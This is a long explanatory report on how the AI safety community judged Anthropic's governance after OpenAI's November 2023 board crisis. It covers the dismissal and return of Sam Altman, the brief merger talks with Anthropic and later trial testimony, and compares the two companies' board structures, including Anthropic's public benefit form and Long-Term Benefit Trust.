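# How the AI safety community scrutinised Anthropic's governance after the OpenAI board crisis

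## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and how Anthropic was governed at the time

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. The founders of both believed that advanced AI could do enormous harm, and both companies adopted unusual corporate structures so that profit would not be the deciding factor.

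In November 2023 OpenAI's governance structure failed to do what many people had expected of it. The board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving. People worried about AI catastrophe then asked whether Anthropic's safeguards, which were new and untested, would withstand pressure from investors. The argument has continued since, and it intensified as Anthropic moved towards selling stock to the public in 2026.

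### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Gifts and grants did not cover the cost of computing, so in 2019 the nonprofit created what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, which was 100 times the stake for the earliest investors, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

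OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business through a chain of entities. It wholly owned a small company that managed both a partnership, in which employees and outside investors held their interests, and the operating business below it. Microsoft, the biggest backer, invested in the operating business. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) puts its share at 49 percent, though Microsoft said in December 2023 that it held no stake in OpenAI. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, despite an investment that passed $13 billion by 2024.

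OpenAI's investors had signed agreements stating that the partnership might never make a profit, that its manager had no obligation to make one, and that the mission took precedence over their returns. OpenAI advised them to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Aprill and colleagues, who work on nonprofit law, explain that the directors owed their fiduciary duties (legally enforceable duties of loyalty and care) to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose. The directors therefore had no duty to protect the value of anyone's stake. Investors also could not vote to remove them.

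The bylaws also let a majority of directors remove a colleague by written consent, with no warning and no formal meeting. Three directors had left during 2023, leaving a board of six, so four votes were enough. Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

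### From 17 to 22 November

On Friday 17 November, around midday in San Francisco, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They told him by video call a few minutes before they told the public. OpenAI's announcement (2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's oversight. The directors offered no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as an employee. He quit within hours, and three senior researchers also resigned. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had reportedly learned of the decision about a minute before the announcement. In a statement that day, he said Microsoft remained committed "to Mira and the team" (Microsoft, 2023).

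On Saturday, investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital began working to bring Altman back. The directors had reportedly agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline for doing so passed without their resignations.

On Sunday 19 November Altman was back at OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who replaced Murati as the second interim chief executive in three days. During the crisis they also approached Anthropic about a merger, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down. Late on Sunday night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. The offer was open to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which carried Financial Times reporting.

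On Monday 20 November, OpenAI staff circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Tech Monitor (2023) reported 505 signatures out of 700 employees early on, and The Irish Times reported 747 out of 770, or 97 percent, by the end of the day. The Associated Press, whose report appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal. That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner holding out. The signatories alleged that when OpenAI's executives urged the board to resign, the board replied that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission.

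By then, investors were exploring legal action. Some OpenAI customers had started talking to Anthropic and to Cohere, another developer, in case OpenAI collapsed. The chief executive of Salesforce was offering to match the salary of any OpenAI researcher who joined his company.

Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news digest from the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached a deal. By 10:15 p.m. Microsoft had updated its page with a message from Altman, who said he was looking forward to returning. It was already Wednesday in Europe, where DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported the news under 22 November, so accounts of the crisis end on either date.

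Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, although Altman regained his the following March. When OpenAI confirmed the arrangements on 29 November, Taylor said that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board and that a committee of directors would oversee a review of what had happened. Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

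### What came out later

During that week, the board gave the public little more than one sentence of explanation. Much of the press described a split inside OpenAI between people who wanted to move fast and people who wanted to be careful, and many readers took the dismissal as an attempt to slow the company down. Toner denied this on 29 November, writing that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company.

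Later evidence mostly supports her account, with some complications. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but in haste, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings come from OpenAI's own summary, and the two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board in the deal that restored Altman. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that nobody had released a written report. A dispute about candour can also concern safety, and in May 2024 Toner said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's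 formal safety processes.

Witnesses gave more detail under oath in 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, went to trial. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for directors that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. Toner testified that Sutskever's approach to her had been a starting point and that there was "no one single cause", according to Newsday. Murati described Altman telling one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). In ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman said there had been misunderstandings: "I was not trying to deceive the board."

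These witnesses were speaking two and a half years later, and several had fallen out with Altman. But Murati and Sutskever had both signed the letter demanding his return, so they were hardly set on removing him at any price. The directors seem to have had substantial complaints on 17 November and published none of them, so the employees who signed the letter the following Monday had no way to weigh the evidence.

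### Anthropic's safeguards

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, founded the company in 2021. By November 2023 Amazon and Google had both invested in it and were supplying it with computing. Anthropic had been a for-profit company from the start, with no nonprofit above it, but it differed from the usual form in two ways. It was a public benefit corporation, and a new body of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, had power over some of its board seats.

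Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has allowed companies to form as public benefit corporations since 2013. Stockholders of an ordinary corporation elect its directors and can remove or sue them, which puts the directors under pressure to prioritise returns. A public benefit corporation writes a public purpose into its certificate of incorporation, the public filing that also sets out its classes of stock and their voting rights. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors may turn down profit to serve that purpose, for instance by holding back a model they think is unsafe, without breaching their duties to stockholders.

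The law also requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted that purpose. But Delaware does not prescribe how much weight directors must give each of the three. A director who makes an informed decision, with no personal conflict of interest, is not liable for it unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

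The balancing duty is hard to enforce, because only stockholders who together hold at least 2 percent of the stock can sue over a breach (in a listed company, 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less). Customers, researchers and members of the public have no standing. Since 2020, the statute has also let a simple majority of the voting stock, rather than two-thirds, drop the public benefit form if the directors propose it. State attorneys general can act to protect a charity's purpose, so they had a say over OpenAI's nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, with the nonprofit still appointing the directors, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

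When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it conceded that the public benefit form makes it lawful for directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to the public or give them a reason to act on its behalf. The trust was meant to give them that reason. It had five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it held a special class of stock, Class T, that let it elect and remove some directors. The number would grow in stages until the trust elected a majority of the board, within four years. The same changes gave investors a board seat of their own.

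The idea for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust dated from the company's first funding round in 2021, when the investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". Anthropic described the trust as an experiment, so it let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman two months after Anthropic announced the trust, when the trustees had not yet elected a director.

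### The safety community

The people who asked most insistently whether all this would work were from the safety community. This report uses that term for the researchers, funders, forum writers and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. They are an informal group. Many write on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum, and many came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The community's largest funder in 2023 was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

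This community had ties to both companies. Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI's 2019 list of its nonprofit's directors included Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before she moved to Georgetown. Shear had spoken publicly about the danger of AI. When Altman returned, he praised Shear's dedication to AI safety in a message to staff.

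The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz had invested in its first funding round, which Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and another funder of safety research, had led. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board of directors, and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. The board picked five people as the first trustees. They included Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center; Zach Robinson, the interim head of Effective Ventures US, an umbrella charity for effective altruist projects; and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation and had been the first director of the Georgetown centre where Toner worked. The other two, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, ran global health and development charities.

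Many of the people judging Anthropic's safeguards knew the people who would operate them, and some had friends at the company or money invested in it. These ties gave them better information than most outsiders had, but also a reason to hope the safeguards would work. People around Anthropic and OpenAI have remained closely connected. For example, Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, now sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

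## The OpenAI board's approach to Anthropic about a merger

On the weekend after they dismissed Altman, OpenAI's directors talked to Anthropic about combining the two companies. The talks ended almost at once and did not affect the outcome of the crisis. But the directors, whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors' returns, had turned to Anthropic's leaders when they ran into trouble. Some people took this as a recommendation of Anthropic, and others as a reason to distrust the directors.

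### What reporters learned in November 2023

The Information, a technology news site, broke the story on Monday 20 November. One person with direct knowledge told its reporter, Stephanie Palazzolo, that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei about a possible merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman as chief executive. Amodei quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. Palazzolo could not establish whether the merger idea had led to any serious discussion.

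Two people briefed on the matter then told Reuters that Amodei had declined both the job and the merger. Dastin and Dugar, in *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*, added that OpenAI would not comment and that Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors, had not immediately replied. The two reports agree, but they may not rest on three independent sources, because one of the Reuters sources could have been Palazzolo's. The people briefed on the matter may also not have taken part in the conversations.

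Amodei was one of four people the board had approached about running OpenAI, according to a follow-up in The Information. The others were Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub; Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI; and Emmett Shear, who accepted. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* puts Amodei ahead of Friedman and Wang. If that is right, he was closer to a first choice than a last resort. But The Decoder was summarising The Information's reporting, so the order is uncertain.

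A merger on these terms would have been commercially odd. Investors valued OpenAI at $80 billion to $90 billion, while Anthropic had reportedly been seeking a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, so OpenAI's board was offering to put the head of a much smaller company in charge. Google and Amazon had committed up to $6 billion to Anthropic, which would have made the deal awkward for Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. Anthropic also stood to gain without a merger, as more than 100 OpenAI customers reportedly contacted it that weekend.

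### Sutskever's deposition

The public knew little more than this for almost two years. On 1 October 2025, Ilya Sutskever gave a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The deposition became public that autumn, and a LessWrong user posted long extracts as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked the questions about Anthropic.

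Sutskever said he first heard of the proposal from Helen Toner, on a call among the directors on Saturday 18 November or possibly the next day. He understood that Anthropic would merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He then joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, where he remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic whom he could not name.

In his deposition, Sutskever recalled Anthropic "expressing their excitement" about the idea and raising the practical challenges it would face. The Information reported that Anthropic had "initially" expressed excitement, which suggests that its interest later faded. But Sutskever mentioned the excitement and the challenges in the same answer about one call, so Anthropic's leaders may have had reservations from the start.

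Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. When Eddy asked why, he said, "I just didn't want to." He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but when she asked whether all of them were, he said only that "none were unsupportive". He thought Toner had been the most supportive, but he could not say definitively that anyone had argued for the merger. The discussions lasted "extremely briefly" and stopped because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what they were.

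Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* suggests that the obstacles probably involved both companies' agreements with their investors. This is a guess, though a plausible one given who the investors were.

This account is partly compatible with the 2023 reports, since Amodei could have refused the job quickly and still spoken warmly about the idea on a call. The reports and the deposition differ more on who started the conversation. The 2023 sources said OpenAI's board approached Amodei. In the deposition, Sutskever said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or the other way round. He then said that "they reached out" with the proposal, which some readers could take to mean Anthropic. But when Eddy asked him directly whether any director had heard from Anthropic that month, he said he had heard only speculation.

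Sutskever was on the call, so his account of it is better evidence than anything from 2023. He also had reasons to dislike the plan. His 52-page memo to the outside directors against Altman faulted him for neither accepting nor rejecting conditions that Amodei had set while still at OpenAI. Amodei had wanted to run all of its research and to have Greg Brockman fired, and a merger would have put him in charge of far more than research. Sutskever told Eddy that he did not know the conditions precisely but thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright.

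He also held equity in OpenAI in 2023, though he testified that he was not concerned about losing it that weekend, and he still held it when he gave evidence. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees but was not sure. The one director known to have opposed the merger therefore had a large stake in OpenAI and an old disagreement with the man who would have run it. None of this shows that he misremembered the call, and he was hardly protecting OpenAI's management, since he confirmed in the same deposition that he had wanted Altman dismissed.

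### Toner's reply and the 2026 trial

Toner answered on social media soon after the deposition came out. "This part is false," she wrote, in a post that Marketing AI Institute quoted. She said she was not the one who set up the call between the board and Anthropic. She also disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that other directors had supported a merger.

In her denial, she accepted that the call took place but did not say who arranged it. Marketing AI Institute had written that Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested the merger, but he had said he did not know who contacted whom.

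In May 2026, the jury at the trial of Musk's case watched a video of Toner's deposition. According to The Verge's live coverage (Field and Lopatto, 2026), she said that the directors had discussed merging with Anthropic and making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. She said the directors had only difficult choices by then, and she thought this one deserved consideration. That sounds more favourable than her post, but she could have considered a merger without supporting it. Sutskever had gone further, calling the other directors "a lot more supportive" and Toner the most supportive of them. But he was comparing them with himself, so he and Toner may still be describing the same conversation, in which he hated the idea and the others were willing to hear it.

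Sutskever testified in person on 11 May. According to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, he confirmed that the remaining directors had met Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. This time he said he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company. He also said his OpenAI stake was now worth about $7 billion, a figure his lawyer had stopped him from giving in the deposition.

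Less is available from the other directors. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, an AI-generated summary of an AOL article, adds a few details that need a better source. According to the summary, former directors called the near-merger "extremely risky", and Toner said the discussion took place on a late-night call while OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign. Tasha McCauley reportedly said that Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, got cold feet after employees revolted. If so, the directors were considering a merger with Anthropic after their original plan for running the company had begun to fail.

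KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury found for OpenAI later in May. Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit commitments, so the verdict does not show whose memory of the merger talks was more accurate. The available information about Anthropic's side comes from unnamed sources and former OpenAI directors, not from the Amodeis.

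| Point | Status | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, with Amodei leading OpenAI | Agreed | The 2023 press sources, Sutskever and Toner |
| The idea came to nothing | Agreed | All accounts; Sutskever adds that the talks were extremely brief |
| Who made the first contact | Disputed | The 2023 sources name OpenAI's board; Sutskever does not know; Toner denies that she arranged the call |
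| Whether other directors favoured a merger | Disputed | Sutskever says they were much more supportive than he was; Toner disagrees |
| Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement | One witness | Sutskever |
| Anthropic ended the talks over practical obstacles | One witness | Sutskever, who cannot say what the obstacles were |

### Did the directors trust Anthropic, or were they too close to it?

The sympathetic interpretation is that the directors wanted leaders who took the dangers of AI more seriously than Altman did. The Information noted at the time that Amodei would be a sensible choice, since he and others had left OpenAI because they thought it was commercialising its technology too quickly. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's charitable mission, not to its survival as an independent business, so they could legitimately consider giving up that independence.

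At least one director seems to have taken this very seriously. The staff letter of 20 November had alleged that the board said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner said it, in a meeting where executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. He remembered her putting it even more directly. For someone who held that view, moving OpenAI's staff and models to a company whose leaders she trusted would have been much better than watching them scatter.

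In October 2023, a few weeks before the dismissal, Toner and two co-authors published a paper for her Georgetown centre about how governments and companies can make their promises credible. They credited Anthropic with holding back its chatbot, Claude, to avoid adding to the rush that followed ChatGPT, and they criticised OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, also notes that she praised Anthropic that month. The paper is the best evidence that a director rated Anthropic's conduct above OpenAI's before the crisis. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, she said in her trial deposition that OpenAI had given safety less priority as its for-profit side grew.

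The board was probably not choosing candidates on safety alone. It also approached Friedman and Wang, neither of whom was known mainly for worrying about AI catastrophe, and its first choice as interim chief executive was Murati, an OpenAI insider. By the time of the call, the directors needed somebody credible who would take the job, and Amodei had run research at OpenAI and was running its closest start-up rival.

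Critics saw a conflict of interest in the same facts. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the benefits of AI. Khosla had an investment to protect and was attacking the dismissal in general. Eddy's questions to Sutskever were more specific. She asked him to confirm that Toner had been associated with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that Open Philanthropy was associated with Holden Karnofsky, that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and that Daniela and Dario Amodei were siblings who both worked at Anthropic.

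Sutskever agreed to most of this, though he was somewhat vague about Open Philanthropy, and the links are real. The merger would have given control of OpenAI to the wife and brother-in-law of Karnofsky, who had co-founded Open Philanthropy, Toner's former employer. Open Philanthropy had also funded OpenAI, and Karnofsky had once sat on OpenAI's board. But by 2023 the family ties were to Anthropic, Moskovitz had invested in it, and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff sat on its board.

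These ties help explain why an OpenAI employee or investor might have doubted that Toner could judge a merger impartially, especially after the October paper, though they do not show that she stood to gain personally from one. Sutskever had doubts before the dismissal. He called the paper "strange" and thought that for a sitting OpenAI director it was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at least at one point he supported the idea. The paper then became part of the case against Altman. According to Field and Lopatto, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, but that director denied saying so.

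In November 2023, some people suspected that the directors had removed Altman to clear the way for a merger they had planned all along. Some history supported the suspicion. Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted on his blog a press report that Amodei and other researchers had gone to OpenAI's board to try to push Altman out before they left to found Anthropic. Three people familiar with that attempt had described it to reporters.

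The later testimony makes a planned merger unlikely. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting for a board on which most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Toner also testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with concerns about Altman (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Anyone secretly planning a merger would therefore have needed the vote of Sutskever, the director who most disliked the idea, and would have had to appoint Murati first. The approach to Anthropic looks much more like improvisation by people who had not expected the staff to revolt.

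Toner's trust in Anthropic's leaders is also hard to separate from her ties to them. People who had spent years in the same small community knew the Amodeis, or knew people who did, and could judge them better than most outsiders could. That was a good reason to call them in an emergency, but it was also why nobody outside the community had to accept the directors' judgment of them. Anthropic's own governance arrangements hardly feature in the episode. Its trustees had been in place publicly for only two months, and Sutskever did not mention them in his answers about the merger, though he remembered talking to the company's founders.

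## The case that Anthropic's structure avoids OpenAI's weaknesses

While OpenAI's directors were talking to the Amodeis about a merger, Anthropic's investors and customers were asking whether a similar crisis could happen at Anthropic. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told all of them that it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (May 2024). Amodei told the magazine that watching the crisis made him feel Anthropic's structure "was the right approach".

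Anthropic announced its trust in September 2023, before the OpenAI crisis. A month later, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explained the legal details. The three lawyers had designed and drafted the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they knew it well and had reason to present it favourably. Neither the announcement nor the paper mentions OpenAI. But all seven of Anthropic's founders had worked there, and Amodei had written most of the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles that OpenAI's investors agreed to put ahead of their returns.

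### Why the founders wanted more than a public benefit corporation

Anthropic based its argument on externalities, the effects of a transaction on people who took no part in it. Smoke from a factory, for example, harms people living downwind who neither own the factory nor buy from it. Customers, employees and suppliers can often negotiate terms that protect them, but the general public has no contract with the company and no bargaining power. Anthropic thought that AI might produce externalities on an unprecedented scale, including threats to national security and to humanity itself, and that laws and social norms had not yet adapted.

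Israel told TIME that the public benefit form gave directors "a flexibility, not a mandate". The form made it harder for stockholders to sue a cautious board, but they could still vote it out.

The founders therefore changed who held some of those votes. Anthropic described the trust as "a different kind of stockholder", one with power over directors and no financial reason to prefer a quick launch. It expected the trustees to act on rare decisions with very large consequences, and not in everyday business, where it thought safety and commercial success usually went together. Anthropic's example was ensuring that managers had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against foreign governments, even if a competitor got to market first.

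### The trust's design in 2023

Anthropic created Class T stock, which only the trust can hold, when it closed its Series C funding round in May 2023. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023), the trust cannot sell the stock and receives no dividends. Morley and colleagues describe its financial value as very small. The stock gives the trust the right to elect and remove a certain number of directors.

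At first the trust could elect one of the five directors. That number would rise to two and then three, with each step depending on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised. The certificate of incorporation set 24 May 2027, four years after the Series C round, as the latest date for the third seat. If Anthropic raised $6 billion, the trust would gain that seat sooner, eight months after the board confirmed the total.

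Amazon and Google invested enough to trigger the second condition. By May 2024 Anthropic had passed its fundraising milestones, and TIME, which had reviewed the incorporation documents, reported that the trust would be entitled to two seats that July and three that November. The trust therefore gained the right to choose a majority about two and a half years before the deadline. Linking the schedule to fundraising helped address worries about investors, because the trust's power grew as they put in more money.

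In autumn 2023 the board had four members and one empty seat. The members were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, who represented the holders of common stock; Luke Muehlhauser, who represented the investors from the first funding round; and Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist who had led the Series C investment. The trust would fill the empty seat first, then take over the right to choose who sat in Muehlhauser's and Daniela Amodei's seats. The founders and their earliest backers had therefore agreed in advance to give up seats, while the newer investors kept theirs.

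Anthropic said it was phasing in its governance structure gradually to allow time to correct mistakes, since nobody had tried such a structure before. It also suspected that young companies work best with simple governance, and that checks and balances matter more once a company's decisions affect many people.

The first five trustees were chosen after a year-long search. Anthropic has said that its board chose them, while TIME reported that its executives did. The difference is small, because the chief executive and president held two of the four occupied board seats. After that, trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Israel told Vox that Anthropic's executives could not veto the trustees' choices. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before making an appointment, and Morley and colleagues compare the arrangement to the way hospital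 directors appoint new directors. Anthropic still described the same process when it announced a new trustee in 2026.

Trustees receive what Vox called "modest" compensation and, unlike a typical director of a start-up, no stock in the company.

Anthropic's trust is an uncommon type called a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of beneficiaries. In other trusts, trustees usually look after property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Because the trust's aim is the same as the company's, the trustees may not ignore stockholders and must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances profit against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Since there are no beneficiaries to enforce the trust, the Trust Agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to some groups of stockholders.

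The trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The certificate of incorporation entitles them to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. One provision gave them five days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of all votes.

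### Where the two structures differed

OpenAI replaced its structure in October 2025, so the comparison that Anthropic's leaders were making applies to the arrangement that existed during the crisis.

| Point | OpenAI in November 2023 | Anthropic in November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom directors answered to | The nonprofit and its mission | Stockholders and, once it had elected any directors, the trust; directors had to balance returns, the people affected and the public purpose |
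| What investors held | A right to capped returns, with no vote on directors | Stock, with votes for some investors and a board seat for those in the Series C and later rounds |
| How control arrived | All at once, when the nonprofit created the company in 2019 | In steps, from one seat of five to three |
| What the controlling body did | Its directors governed the company and could dismiss the chief executive | Trustees elected and removed some directors, who governed the company |

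Israel relied heavily on the difference in directors' duties. OpenAI's directors owed no duties to investors, but every Anthropic director owes duties to stockholders, including the directors the trust elects. TIME explained that the trust's directors therefore probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board did.

Anthropic also treated its investors differently. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI, so when it wanted Altman back, it offered jobs to him and his staff. Anthropic created a board seat for its newer investors so that the board would hear their views directly. Investors who can argue with the other directors before a decision have less need to fight it afterwards.

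Israel said that Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest backers, held no voting stock, so they could not elect directors or take part in a stockholder override. Each owned less than 15 percent of the company, according to a person familiar with the matter. Microsoft, by contrast, was entitled to almost half of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment. "It's just worlds apart," Amodei told TIME. He may be right about votes and ownership, but Amazon and Google had supplied about $6 billion of the $7 billion Anthropic had raised in a year.

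The last difference is that Anthropic's trustees do not run the company. OpenAI's directors were responsible for overseeing its managers and making some of its most important commercial decisions. Fan and Nguyen (2025) note in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that the directors were to decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, at which point Microsoft's licences would no longer apply. Anthropic's trustees make no decisions of this kind. About two weeks after the crisis began, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*) that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it had elected three of the five directors.

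The spokesperson's description was accurate but incomplete. Directors appoint and dismiss a company's chief executive, so trustees who choose most of the directors can choose people who want a new one. Amodei acknowledged this in a 2026 Bloomberg interview, saying that the trust could remove board members and even cause him to lose his job, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*. The spokesperson may have described only the trust's direct power in 2023 because the company had nervous customers to reassure.

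The claim that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic was strongest when Israel first made it, because two of the four directors were then Amodei and his sister, and the other two could not have formed a majority against him. Once the trust could fill three seats, a sudden dismissal became possible in principle. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see a similar episode happening there, although she thought stability was one of the company's main aims.

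The reassurance also depends on which part of the OpenAI crisis a person feared. Anthropic's customers and investors feared that a few directors might suddenly dismiss a successful chief executive. The safety community worried about the opposite result too, since a board that existed to restrain a company had tried to act and had lost within five days. Israel was addressing customers and investors, and his point about directors' duties reassures them but makes the trust a weaker restraint. TIME observed that directors elected by the trust would in practice face incentives similar to those of the rest of the board.

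A defender can reply that a limited power is more likely to hold up when it is first used. OpenAI's directors had almost unlimited legal authority but could not keep Altman out. Trustees who work through directors, with investors represented on the same board, are less likely to provoke a revolt. This is plausible, but the OpenAI crisis is weak evidence for it. The staff who threatened to leave objected to losing Altman and to a board that would not explain itself, and neither problem depends on whether directors owe duties to a nonprofit or to stockholders.

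### A dispute over releasing a model

Suppose that in November 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had each trained a new model, and that testers had found signs that it could help someone make a biological weapon. At each company, the chief executive thinks the safeguards are good enough and wants to launch before a competitor does, but some directors want three more months of testing. Israel described the general problem to TIME, saying that a company gains a clear economic advantage from having the best model on the market for longer, but that more testing gives it more confidence that a launch is safe.

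At OpenAI, the cautious directors would need four of the six votes, so the three outsiders would have to persuade Altman, Brockman or Sutskever. OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rule might help them, because Sutskever held equity and would have to stand aside if the board treated the launch as a conflict between investors and the mission. The three outsiders would then be a majority of those voting.

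The directors could then order the delay immediately, without investors' consent. If Altman launched the model anyway, they could dismiss him. All this assumes that the staff would accept the decision and that the directors knew about the test results. Toner later said that Altman had misinformed the directors about OpenAI's safety processes. Anyone who thought the directors were wrong could not vote against them and could only put pressure on them from outside, as happened that November.

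Anthropic's four directors would face the same question with different duties. They could lawfully delay the model but would have to weigh the stockholders' losses. If the Amodeis wanted to launch, Muehlhauser and Razavi could at most produce a tie. The trustees could ask to see the test results and could talk to the directors, but they could not order a delay. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers listed a model launch among the actions that require advance notice.

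The trustees' one important option was to fill the empty seat. The new director could have broken an even split among the other four, provided that Muehlhauser and Razavi both wanted to wait and that the trustees found someone suitable before the launch date.

The trust's position is much stronger after the final step, when it would have chosen three of the five directors. If those three agreed that the model needed more testing, they could vote for the delay and replace a chief executive who refused to comply. If they sided with the chief executive, the trustees could remove them and elect others. But the trustees would first have to hear about the dispute, agree among themselves and find replacements, and a company can release a model in a day.

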